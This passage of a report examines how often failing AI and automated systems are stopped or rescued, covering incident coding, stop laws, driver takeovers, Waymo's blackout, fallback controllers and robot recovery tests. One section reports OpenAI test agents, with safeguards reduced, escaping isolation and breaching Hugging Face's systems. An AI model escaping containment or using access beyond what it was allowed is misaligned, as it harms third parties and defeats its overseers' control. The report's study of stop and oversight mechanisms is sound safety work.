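The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of incidents and on whether a stop had been feasible in 60%. Chance alone would have produced agreement about 63% of the time on the first question, because "no stop" was such a common answer, and about 41% of the time on the second. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second. Perez also reviewed 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, choosing difficult ones, and changed the coding of five.

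The finding that most incidents had no stop is reasonably reliable. Among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, the share was 82.6%. The figure of 340 unused stops is much less reliable. If a company could have switched off its own system but had no legal duty to do so, one coder might call that stop available, while another might say that the authority to require it was missing. The models split in this way on 273 of the 972 incidents, and when no other rule settled the matter, Perez counted the stop as available. The true number of unused stops may therefore be lower. The count of 506 legal gaps also depends on Perez's rule of classing deepfakes and similar AI-generated content as a legal problem.

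A stop in this study is not necessarily a rescue, either. Uber suspended its self-driving tests in 2018 after one of its cars had killed a pedestrian. The study counts this as a stop, but it would be a failure in a failure-to-rescue rate. By contrast, a shopping centre withdrew its security robots within days of one running into a small child, and the study does not count this as a stop because the harm was over.

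### Why a database of harms overstates failure to rescue

The 80% is not a failure-to-rescue rate, because successful rescues are less likely to reach a public database. Perez makes the same point, but adds that the database includes some near-harms, so it captures some successful stops.

The size of this selection bias depends on how much more likely an incident is to enter the database if nobody stopped it:

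recorded odds of no stop = true odds × reporting ratio

Of the recorded incidents, 972 had no stop and 241 had one, so about 80% had no stop. The true share depends on how likely each kind of incident is to be recorded, and nobody knows how those likelihoods compare. If they were equal, the true share without a stop would also be 80%. If incidents without a stop were four times as likely to be recorded, it would be 50%, and if they were 36 times as likely, it would be 10%.

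The count of 32 built-in stops is probably the most underestimated figure in the table. An automatic cut-off that works within a second may prevent the harm entirely and so keep the incident out of the records, while a court order usually comes after months of harm and press coverage. Perez finds that institutions stop harmful AI far more often than switches do. That is true of the recorded incidents, but we would see the same pattern if switches worked so well that most of their successes went unnoticed.

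Comparisons within the database are somewhat more useful. Stops occurred in 32% of the 120 incidents involving agents that acted with little supervision, compared with 18% of the 883 involving systems that weren't agents. Where a stop was possible but absent, the missing part was technical in 30 of 35 cases involving these agents and legal in 467 of 538 cases involving non-agent systems. A law that lets a regulator halt an agent will achieve little if nobody has built a way to halt it. These comparisons still depend on reporting being similarly biased for both kinds of system, and the coders were less reliable at judging autonomy than at judging what had stopped a system.

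### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with their safeguards deliberately reduced. According to Perez, about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from each other began communicating and reached the open internet. About 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) that they carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend.

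Hugging Face's security team and its own AI agents detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's security team also noticed unusual activity, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. Hugging Face, the victim, imposed the stop. It could shut the intruding agents out of its systems but had no control over the computers they were running on.

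Whether this was a successful rescue depends on which outcome it was supposed to prevent. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, so the rescue came too late to prevent a breach. The company found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets, so the rescue worked if the aim was to prevent tampering with those. An evaluator who counted only the stops that OpenAI made would have left this rescue out, whether it was judged a success or a failure.

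### What the law requires

Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in seven. Only three, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, cover halting a running system. The other four, two from China and one each from South Korea and California, apply to a service or to a customer's right to use the system.

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must build in a stop button or something similar for the person overseeing it. A company using the system must suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk. Public authorities can have a system withdrawn from the market or recalled, but the Act doesn't give them the power to operate the stop button themselves.

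The stop-button rule isn't in force yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

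In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can ask a company to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people, and the company must comply unless it has good cause not to. In Vietnam, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and the authorities can also require a suspension. The United States has no federal equivalent. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require large developers to maintain the ability to shut down their systems and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown, but it hasn't become law. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that included a shutdown requirement.

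None of the binding provisions requires a measured success rate. The EU rule requires a means of stopping the system but doesn't specify how often or how quickly it must work. Microsoft's voluntary Responsible AI Standard comes a little closer, since it requires developers to describe how to turn features off and how long the change takes to reach every place the system runs. None of these rules sets numerical limits like those aviation regulators set for collision-avoidance systems.

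Mandatory incident reports won't supply the missing rate. The AI Act requires providers to report a serious incident within 15 days at most, but a stop that prevents the harm may leave no serious incident to report, so the reports will underrepresent successful stops, as the incident database does.

The EU's forthcoming technical standards for high-risk systems could set a minimum success rate for stopping a system. If they required 99%, a company would need about 300 varied trials of the complete rescue without a failure to show that it complied.

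## Human takeover

Stopping a system is enough only if it can safely stay stopped. A car in a motorway lane usually needs someone to take over the driving, and that person may have been reading a moment earlier.

*A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* divides a driver's takeover into perception (noticing the problem), cognition (understanding it), decision-making and response, all of which must happen before time runs out. Perception and cognition both belong to the detection stage of a rescue, but a driver can notice a problem without understanding it. For example, an alarm will make most drivers look up, but they still have to work out where the other cars are.

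### Which takeovers to count

The basic measure is

takeover success rate = requests that end in a safe state within the time available ÷ all takeover requests

A request for help that nobody answers counts as a failed takeover. Suppose a system gets into trouble 100 times. It asks for help 90 times, somebody responds to 80 of those requests, and 72 of the responses bring it to a safe state in time. The success rate is 90% for requests that got a response, 80% for all requests, and 72% for all the times the system got into trouble. A company could truthfully publish any of these figures. The 80% measures how well people handle requests, while the 72% also counts as failures the ten times the system never asked for help.

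Taking over can be hardest when the automated system gives no warning. TU Dresden (2022) describes test drives in which people circled a track several times before anything unusual happened. They coped well with false alarms but had difficulty when the system failed to warn them of a critical situation.

A takeover request can also come too late for the driver to respond. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two real cars in situations that made them drift out of their lanes. On average, one car warned the driver 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. Drivers take about 2.7 seconds on average to respond, so the takeover would usually fail however attentive the driver was. Evaluators should record how much time each request allowed, so that they don't blame drivers for late warnings.

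### Drivers who responded and still crashed

In *Highly automated driving*, Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025) put 118 drivers aged 20 to 60 in a simulator. The car drove itself at 110 km/h behind another vehicle while the driver read a text on a side screen. After about six minutes, the vehicle in front changed lanes, revealing a stationary vehicle eight seconds ahead, and the car issued a takeover request. Two faster cars were approaching in the next lane, and the first entered the driver's blind spot three seconds after the request.

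Of the 113 drivers in the analysis, 50 (44%) hit another vehicle, usually the first of the fast cars. All 113 had responded to the request, so a test that only checked for a response would have recorded no failures. Of the 63 who avoided a collision, 41 stopped or slowed sharply and let both cars pass, and the other 22 merged between the two cars.

The researchers excluded five drivers because of technical problems or improper takeovers, which included not responding, losing control and swerving into the emergency lane. A rescue measure should count a driver who never responds as a failure, but one who stops safely in the emergency lane has arguably succeeded. Depending on how many of the five failed, the failure rate for all 118 drivers was between 42% and 47%. The exclusions make little difference here, but similar exclusions could hide most of the failures in a study where few drivers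 crash.

Schnebelen and colleagues chose this scenario because it had split drivers fairly evenly in an earlier study, where 59% collided, so the 44% isn't an estimate of how often takeovers fail on real roads. It does show how much can go wrong after a driver has taken control. Asked afterwards which vehicles had been around them, drivers who had avoided a collision remembered the traffic somewhat better, but the difference was small enough to be chance, given how many comparisons the researchers made.

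*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) reports on 16,446 recordings from real roads of 364 drivers taking over from driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while the driver watches the road. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. Time to collision is how long the two vehicles would take to collide if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of these cases, its lowest value was smaller in the five seconds after the handover than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the average time to collision was shortest about 1.2 seconds after the handover.

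The drivers didn't necessarily make things worse, because the gap was already shrinking and would have kept shrinking until the brakes took effect. Finding out whether the system would have done better requires replaying the same moment without the handover, which is impossible on a real road. The recordings also can't provide a failure rate, because they include only drivers who took over. But an evaluator who stopped measuring at the handover would often miss the most dangerous moment.

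### Why the average response time is misleading

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 520 average response times from 129 studies, nearly all in simulators. Drivers responded sooner in urgent situations and when the request to take over included a sound or vibration. They responded later when they were holding a device or doing something that required looking away from the road.

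*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, reports that the average time drivers took to take over control ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72. These are group averages, so individual drivers vary even more. Wang and Zhou cite a study by Eriksson and Stanton in which drivers took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds when there was no emergency.

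An average response time can't show how many drivers ran out of time. Suppose there are two groups of 100 drivers, and every driver has seven seconds to respond. In the first group, everyone takes three seconds. In the second, 90 drivers take two seconds and ten take 12. Both groups average three seconds, but ten drivers in the second group respond too late.

Real response times are skewed by a long tail of slow drivers. Zhang and colleagues found that the mean was about 1.12 times the median in studies that reported both. They also found that response times varied more in groups with slower averages, so a safety margin that suits a fast group may be too small for a slow one.

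Drivers also need time to act after taking control. In an experiment Liang and colleagues describe, they needed at least four seconds to keep collisions down to the researchers' target. If drivers had seven seconds in total, they would have to take control within three. If response times follow a right-skewed lognormal curve with the pooled mean of 2.72 seconds and the mean-to-median ratio of 1.12, only about 1% of drivers would take longer than seven seconds, but about a third would take longer than three. These estimates are rough because the pooled mean mixes urgent and relaxed situations.

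Faster responses aren't necessarily safer. Sekadakis and Yannis pooled 51 studies and found that shorter takeover times were associated with harder braking and swerving and less steady lane-keeping, according to the road safety observatory NRSO. Urgent situations may cause both the quick takeovers and the rough driving. Allowing much more time isn't a complete solution, as Liang and colleagues found that drivers may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm. They suggest predicting how long each driver will need and adding a buffer. In the studies they compared, the recommended time limits left drivers an average of six seconds beyond a response time of 2.65 seconds.

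An evaluator should report the share of takeovers that ended safely in time, along with the slowest response times. If 95% of drivers respond in time, the other 5% need a different kind of rescue.

### More automation and worse recovery

People may also get worse at rescuing a system as it takes over more of their work. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) tested this by combining 18 experiments and ranking the systems by degree of automation, which is higher for a machine that chooses and carries out an action than for one that only displays information. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people were less aware of the situation and performed worse when the automation failed.

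More automation can make bad outcomes rarer even when it leaves operators worse at rescue. Suppose something goes wrong in 10% of a system's runs and its operators fail to rescue 10% of those, so 1% of runs end badly. In a more automated version, something goes wrong in only 2% of runs, but the operators are out of practice and fail to rescue 30% of those. Only 0.6% of runs now end badly, even though the failure-to-rescue rate has tripled. A company would be right to switch to the more automated version, and it would also have good reason to train its operators.

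Researchers disagree about how far the 18 experiments apply to real workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such data can predict performance in a reasonably complex system, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. They prefer to build design principles from observations in complex settings. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends the trade-off model and argues that adjusting it can answer some of the criticism of its usefulness to designers.

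Given this disagreement, a company that plans to rely on its operators has good reason to test them on its own system. The test should include people who have used the automation for years, because a short experiment can show that someone has lost track of a situation but not that their skills have faded from disuse.

### The nurses who followed a wrong prediction

An AI system can also mislead the person who takes over from it, even if that person has lost no skill. In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), researchers describe their study of 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses, who each reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. Some had no AI help. Others saw a predicted chance that the patient would need emergency attention, notes highlighting important data, or both.

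The researchers measured how well participants told emergencies from other cases. Participants did 53% to 67% better with the most accurate AI predictions than without AI, and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. A score 100% worse would mean that they gave both kinds of patient the same ratings on average, and anything beyond that would mean that they were more worried about the patients who weren't emergencies. Adding the notes to the predictions made no significant difference.

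The participants could handle some of these cases easily without AI, but the AI's prediction changed how they read the patient's data, and they didn't reliably notice when it was wrong. This is a form of common-cause failure, because the same error makes both the AI system and the person who is supposed to correct it fail.

An average over all cases would hide this harm. If good predictions are much more common than bad ones, the AI could help overall. But a rescuer matters most when the AI has failed, and those are the cases where the AI's influence did the most harm. A test of human oversight should therefore include cases where the AI is confidently wrong, and compare people who see its output with people who don't.

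The study didn't test a full rescue, because the patients were historical cases and nobody had to treat them. It suggests having the person record a judgment before seeing the AI's prediction, an easy precaution that it didn't test.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo had about 1,000 driverless taxis there, and many stopped at junctions with their hazard lights blinking and blocked traffic.

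Waymo's cars don't transfer control to a human. When a car can't confidently determine how to proceed, it sends a request to a remote operator, who can recommend an action but doesn't drive, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The car then usually continues on its own.

In *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo says that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But a car occasionally asks an operator to confirm that it is safe to go. With so many lights out, these requests spiked and formed a backlog. Waymo says some cars waited a long time for an answer, which added to the congestion.

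Waymo suspended the service that evening, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves. Tow truck operators told Axios that they had spent hours removing cars. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, heard that some cars were blocking emergency vehicles and phoned Waymo's chief executive to ask for them to be moved, and the company moved them. Service resumed on Sunday afternoon.

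Outside experts at first suspected that the blackout had cut the mobile connection between the cars and the operators. The legal scholar Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggested that the cars may instead have rejected the operators' advice, or that the company may have managed the queue badly. Waymo's explanation supports an overloaded queue, but the company did not say whether lost connections made the overload worse.

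Smith also noticed that some of the stopped taxis were blocking others. Answering requests in order of arrival works poorly in a jam, because a car at the back can't move even after an operator tells it to go. Operators need to find the car at the front and free it first.

Waymo's account doesn't include the number of requests, the number of operators or the length of the delays, so outsiders can't use it to calculate a failure-to-rescue rate. The 7,000 crossings can't replace those figures, because a car that crossed without asking for help didn't need a rescue. The blackout shows that waiting for an operator isn't always safe. Smith says that if a car pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't, the industry should arguably put it in a lower class of automation that still depends on a person.

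Waymo has since begun sending its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. Fewer confirmation requests would give operators more time for difficult cases. But Waymo introduced the requests as a precaution, and without them, any mistakes that operators were catching would go uncorrected. To judge the change, outsiders would need to know how often operators had told a car not to go.

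### How many operators a surge requires

The number of busy operators depends on how often requests arrive and how long each takes:

average number of busy operators = requests per hour × seconds per request ÷ 3,600

With 1,000 requests an hour at 30 seconds each, about 8.3 operators are busy on average. With 10,000 requests an hour, the number is 83. (These are illustrative figures, not Waymo's.)

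A company can't staff exactly to the average, because requests bunch together. The standard queueing formula assumes that requests arrive at random and that some take much longer than others. For 1,000 requests an hour, it gives these average waits:

| Operators | Average wait before an operator responds |
|---|---|
| 9 | 34 seconds |
| 10 | 9 seconds |
| 12 | 1.4 seconds |

Ten operators, who can answer 1,200 requests an hour, therefore seem like enough on a normal day. In a blackout that produced 10,000, they would fall behind almost at once. The queue would eventually stop growing, because a waiting car sends no new requests. But if all 1,000 cars in a fleet were waiting, ten operators would take 50 minutes to answer each one once, and a freed car might get stuck again at the next dark traffic light.

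Now suppose all 1,000 cars ask for help at the same moment and each needs an answer within two minutes. Ten operators can answer only 40 in that time, so the takeover success rate is 4% even if every answer is correct. An evaluator who tested the operators with one request at a time could have measured a rate close to 100%.

The skill of individual operators is therefore a poor predictor of how a fleet will cope when a single cause makes many cars need help at once. The company could keep 83 or more operators available, but most of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Halving the time per request or the number of requests would halve the staff needed. The company could also make waiting less dangerous, for example by having cars pull over before they ask for help. If a car can safely wait an hour, ten operators may be enough.

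### Drills to prove that people can take over

Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, argues that a fallback that exists on paper but lacks the resources to carry it out "is not a control". Shelby writes about financial companies, which often name human oversight as their protection against AI failures. That protection works only if the company has enough staff who can still do the work without AI and who practise often enough. For example, a company might introduce an AI assistant for customer questions and keep its call centre as the fallback. If it then cuts call centre staff to save money, those who remain may be unable to handle the calls when the assistant fails.

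Shelby proposes that companies test their fallbacks by using them. After the blackout, the self-driving safety expert Philip Koopman similarly told Axios that Waymo should hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials.

A useful drill would switch off the AI, or send a surge of requests, during an ordinary shift with the usual staff. The evaluator would set the time limit and required success rate beforehand and count every request, including those still waiting at the end. If a company claims its staff can replace the AI for three days, an hour-long drill isn't enough, because it won't show whether the night shift can cope or whether people become exhausted.

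People may perform unusually well in a drill they know is coming. A manager may call in the best operators, and everyone will be watching the screen. The driving studies support part of this concern. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers responded faster if they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. *Modeling take-over performance in level 3 conditionally automated vehicles* (2018) analysed 753 simulated takeovers and checked the results against 729 more from other experiments. Repetition, the time available and the density of traffic were among the strongest influences on performance. The driver's age and other activities mattered much less.

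The same results are a good reason to hold drills, since practice seems to make people better at taking over. The problem is using the same drill both to train people and to measure them. A company could announce its training drills and then measure performance in separate, unannounced ones, using scenarios the staff haven't practised. Only the first attempt at each scenario should count. Comparing announced with unannounced results would also show how much advance warning raises scores.

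Safety limits the use of surprise tests, because nobody should disable a car's automation on a busy motorway to see whether the driver is paying attention. Simulators and closed tracks are safer, but people know they are being tested. A company can test remote operators without telling them by adding recorded requests to their normal queue. A full surge of requests would delay answers to real cars, so the company would need to test that with a second team on a copy of the system.

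Drills are also too rare to provide strong evidence by themselves. If a company holds four a year and passes them all, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is still about 53%. Each drill might include hundreds of requests, which would give a good estimate of how well individual operators answer them. But the company would still have tested only four times whether its staffing, communications and queue management work together.

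## Automatic fallback controllers

A car that can't safely wait for a remote operator needs a fallback that works without one. Engineers usually build it from three parts, in a design known as the Simplex architecture or, more broadly, runtime assurance:

- a main controller, which performs well but which nobody has proved safe;
- a simpler trusted controller, which keeps the system out of danger;
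- a monitor, which switches from one to the other.

Engineers first used Simplex to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update controllers online, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). It also suits systems based on machine learning. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that neither testing nor verification before deployment can guarantee that such a system will behave only in ways its developers anticipated. Simplex lets engineers use a main controller they haven't proved safe, as long as they prove that the monitor will switch to the trusted controller in time and that the trusted controller can then keep the system safe.

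### When to switch

The monitor has to switch to the trusted controller while that controller can still bring the system to a safe state. Engineers work out in advance the set of conditions from which it can do this, called its region of attraction. The monitor must switch if the system might otherwise leave that region before the next chance to switch.

A fallback controller can recover a system only from a limited region of states. The edge of this region is a kind of recoverability horizon, which engineers have to calculate beforehand. The calculation should make recovery from inside the region close to certain.

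For a car whose trusted controller simply brakes, the calculation is

distance needed = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

The delay runs from the moment the danger arises until the brakes take hold. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), a car that slows by 8 metres per second every second needs 25 metres to stop. A delay of half a second adds 10 metres, so the monitor has to trigger the brakes at least 35 metres from an obstacle. At 30 metres per second, the total is 71 metres, so the trigger distance has to increase with speed.

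Suppose engineers add a 5-metre margin and set the slower car's trigger at 40 metres. The table shows how three faults would defeat the trigger.

| Fault | Result |
|---|---|
| None | The car stops 5 metres short |
| Late switch: the delay is 1 second instead of 0.5 | It hits the obstacle at 32 km/h |
| Wrong reading: the sensors place the obstacle 10 metres too far away | It hits the obstacle at 32 km/h |
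| Outside design conditions: on a wet road, the car slows by only 5 metres per second every second | It hits the obstacle at 36 km/h |

The brakes work perfectly on the dry road, so a test of the brakes alone would miss the first two faults. Late switching seems common in robots, judging by the late alarms in *RESCUE*.

Switching back and forth between controllers can also defeat a fallback. The trusted controller slows the car, the monitor detects that the danger has passed and returns control, and the main controller speeds up again because it still hasn't detected the obstacle. Each switch adds another delay. Designers usually solve this by requiring a larger safety margin for handing control back than for taking it away, or by keeping the trusted controller in charge for a minimum time.

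A larger margin protects against late switches and wrong readings, but it also makes the car brake unnecessarily more often, which raises the disruption rate. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) presents a system meant to reduce this conflict for mobile robots. The system recalculates the safe region for the current context and can choose between several trusted controllers, so it restricts the main controller less. It kept the robot safe when the researchers deliberately introduced faults and when the main controller had learned by imitating examples.

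### Fighter jets that pull up by themselves

Fallbacks that take over from people have a longer record in the field than those that take over from AI. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) keeps F-16s from flying into the ground, the cause of 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system predicts collisions using the aircraft's position, its performance and a digital terrain map. If a collision is imminent, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up hard, though the pilot can override it.

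The system waits until the last moment to act, so it rarely needs to interrupt a pilot who is flying low on purpose. Air Combat Command requires it to activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision.

Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, probably because it dates from a slightly different time. Neither count comes with figures for the crashes the system failed to prevent or the times it pulled up needlessly. Twelve saves would mean a failure-to-rescue rate of 0% if there were no misses, but 20% if there were three.

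The laboratory also says that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths caused by flying into the ground. Even if it had saved 12 aircraft out of 12, we could only be 95% confident that its success rate was above about 78%. The 98% figure must therefore have another basis, such as simulations or a review of past crashes.

Counting saves also requires someone to judge what would have happened without the system. In one case, a student pilot passed out during a high-speed manoeuvre and the aircraft headed for the ground. Auto GCAS began to pull up, and the pilot came round and pulled harder. That aircraft would very probably have crashed without Auto GCAS, but in cases where the pilot stayed conscious, the pilot might sometimes have pulled up in time unaided.

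A count of activations would miss emergencies in which the system wasn't working. In May 2023, an F-16 lost part of its electrical power 11 seconds after taking off from Osan Air Base in South Korea. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, the power loss made the pilot's main horizon display unreliable, with no warning that it was wrong. It also disabled Auto GCAS and the button that lets a pilot start the same recovery manually. In thick cloud, with the main and standby displays disagreeing, the pilot couldn't tell which way was up. The pilot ejected 710 feet above the ground and sustained minor injuries, and the aircraft was destroyed.

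This was a common-cause failure, and the probability of failure on demand should include it. Restoring power to Auto GCAS alone might not have helped, since the navigation data it relies on had also become invalid. The ejection seat saved the pilot, but the $29 million aircraft was lost, so whether the rescue succeeded depends on whether the bad outcome is defined as death or loss of the aircraft.

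Needless activations are easier to study in test flights. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System*, describe an experimental system for light aircraft that had few of them in 53 flights totalling 61.3 hours. Even with none, the rule of three would only put the rate below about one in 20 flight hours. The flights are even less useful for estimating how many lives the system would save, because general aviation in the United States, which includes light aircraft, has only about one fatal accident per 100,000 flight hours. LeClair and colleagues suggest using the risk ratio, a measure from airliners' collision-avoidance systems that would also count any collisions the system causes.

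### What a reduction in crashes measures

Automatic emergency braking has a much larger record. The system applies the brakes if a car is about to hit something and the driver hasn't reacted. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025) describes a study that combined carmakers' equipment records with police crash reports, covering 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes. The study found that cars with the system had 49% fewer crashes into the back of another vehicle. Cars with the version that detects pedestrians had only 9% fewer frontal crashes with people outside vehicles.

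The 49% doesn't mean that braking works 49% of the time it activates. Imagine 100 situations that would end in a crash without the system. The brakes activate in 80 of them and prevent 49 crashes, leaving 31 crashes despite the braking and 20 in which the system did nothing. The brakes also activate 4,920 times when there would have been no crash anyway. The same events then give four very different rates:

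| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in crashes | 49 of 100 | 49% |
| Crashes prevented when the brakes activated and a crash was otherwise certain | 49 of 80 | 61% |
| Activations with no crash afterwards | 4,969 of 5,000 | 99% |
| Activations that prevented a crash | 49 of 5,000 | 1% |

Neither the 99% nor the 1% shows how many crashes the system prevents, though a carmaker could advertise the first and a driver annoyed by needless braking could quote the second.

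The reduction in crashes with automatic emergency braking is close to a paired rescue rate. By that measure, the system fails to prevent about half of rear-end crashes and about nine in ten frontal crashes with pedestrians and others outside vehicles. But researchers have to estimate the reduction by comparing cars that have the system with cars that don't, and the drivers of those cars may differ too.

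It is also a net figure, with any crashes the system caused already subtracted. If an equipped car braked needlessly and was hit from behind, a study that counted only crashes in which the equipped car hit something in front would miss that crash. Braking that slows a car from 60 km/h to 20 km/h before impact may save a life but doesn't prevent a crash.

The 9% also doesn't show which stage failed. The pedestrian system may often fail to detect people, or it may detect them too late to stop. To know whether to improve the sensors or the braking rule, engineers need the number of activations and the speed and distance at each one.

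### The Cruise crash

An emergency braking system can only brake, but a driverless car may have to select from several responses. On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, selected the wrong one. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to investigate the technical cause and released Exponent's findings (Cruise, 2024).

A human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of the Cruise car in the next lane. The car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with its left front wheel and stopped less than two seconds after the impact. It had detected a collision but located her incorrectly. Just before the impact, only her raised leg was visible to the relevant sensors, and the system classified the collision as a side impact.

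The car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there after a frontal collision. After a side collision, it was programmed to pull over to the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but because of an error in its map, the system didn't classify the location as a suitable place to stop. The car moved off again within a tenth of a second of stopping and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph.

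Exponent found no evidence of a hardware or software fault that could have contributed. The fallback carried out the response its designers had chosen for a side collision after a different kind of collision. To find this problem, an evaluator would have had to test whether the car chose the right response after many kinds of collision, including ones that hid the victim from its sensors. Testing how reliably the car could pull over would not have revealed it.

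A simpler check finally stopped the car. With the pedestrian trapped underneath, the wheels turned by different amounts, and the mismatch triggered a second stop even though the car still hadn't recognised that she was there. Without that check, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024). A fallback doesn't always need to identify the problem correctly, provided that its response is safe for all the likely explanations. Here, staying still after the collision would have been safer whether the impact was to the front or the side.

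Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote staff before moving after a collision. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already pulling over. Koopman suggests that criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to program its cars to clear the road quickly. Staying stopped can also be dangerous, as Waymo's blackout showed, so the right response depends on whether anyone might be under or near the car.

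The car was moving to reach what engineers call a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the term only means a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and the remaining risk need not be minimal. An evaluator who counted every car that pulled over as a successful rescue would include a car that dragged someone to the kerb.

The crash also shows how little time a fallback may have. The pedestrian landed in the car's lane 0.78 seconds before the impact, and Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her only by starting to brake by then. It sent the command to brake 0.25 seconds before the impact and had slowed by only half a mile per hour when it hit her.

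Exponent thought the car might have hit the pedestrian even if it had reacted when the Nissan struck her, 2.9 seconds earlier. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own figures. The car travelled about 75 feet in those 2.9 seconds, and Exponent's calculation implies that it needed about 22 feet to stop. If the car had treated a collision in the next lane as a reason to brake, the fallback would probably have had enough time to stop it.

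### Backup controllers for robots

Tests of recovery in learned robot controllers rarely use a trusted controller in the Simplex sense. Most measure whether the robot's own controller can recover, or add a recovery method that nobody has proved safe, such as the AI supervisor in RoboHarness-Zero. These tests still give some idea of how hard it is to take over during a failure.

*RoboRecover* (2026) tested six robot controllers from normal starting positions and from positions in which an earlier run had already gone off course, keeping the task and the standard for success the same. From normal starts, every controller succeeded at least 85% of the time on a standard set of simulated tasks. From the off-course positions, the best controller succeeded only 64.4% of the time.

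The ranking also changed. UnifoLM succeeded in 98.8% of normal runs but only 48% of the runs that had gone off course, compared with 94.2% and 64.4% for π0.5. An engineer who chose a backup by its success rate in normal runs would pick UnifoLM, even though π0.5 is better at recovering runs that have gone off course, which is what a backup has to do. Tests of a backup should therefore start from the kinds of situation in which the monitor will hand over control.

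*RoboRecover* counted a recovery only if the robot completed the task. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026), which tested general-purpose AI agents controlling robots directly, counted recoveries from individual failed actions. The agents recovered from 57.7% of failed actions by the end of the run, or 60.7% if every run has equal weight. After a missed grasp, for example, a new grasp counted as a recovery once the object visibly rose with the gripper. The robot could still drop the object later, so neither figure is comparable with the 64.4%.

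Other researchers add a recovery method to an existing controller without retraining it. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) tried this with three controllers on a set of long simulated tasks and three other sets. The researchers chose the settings using some of the long-task runs, then checked the result on fresh ones:

| Controller | Fewer failures, long tasks | Fewer failures, all tasks | Gain in success rate, long tasks | Same gain, fresh runs only |
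|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 19.0% | 20.3% | 7.4 points | 7.2 points |
| π0.5 | 30.3% | 26.2% | 1.6 points | 0.7 points |
| π0-FAST | 48.2% | 19.6% | 7.1 points | 7.4 points |

π0.5 fails on only about 5% of the long tasks, so preventing 30% of its failures adds less than two points to its success rate. On the fresh runs, the gain was less than half as large, possibly because the chosen settings partly fitted the luck of the earlier runs. For the other two controllers, the gains held up well. *RESETTLE* (2026), another add-on, avoids the problem by setting its intervention thresholds from training data, without using any test results.

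Like the reduction in car crashes, the reductions in failures are net figures, so they don't show how many successful runs the add-on spoiled.

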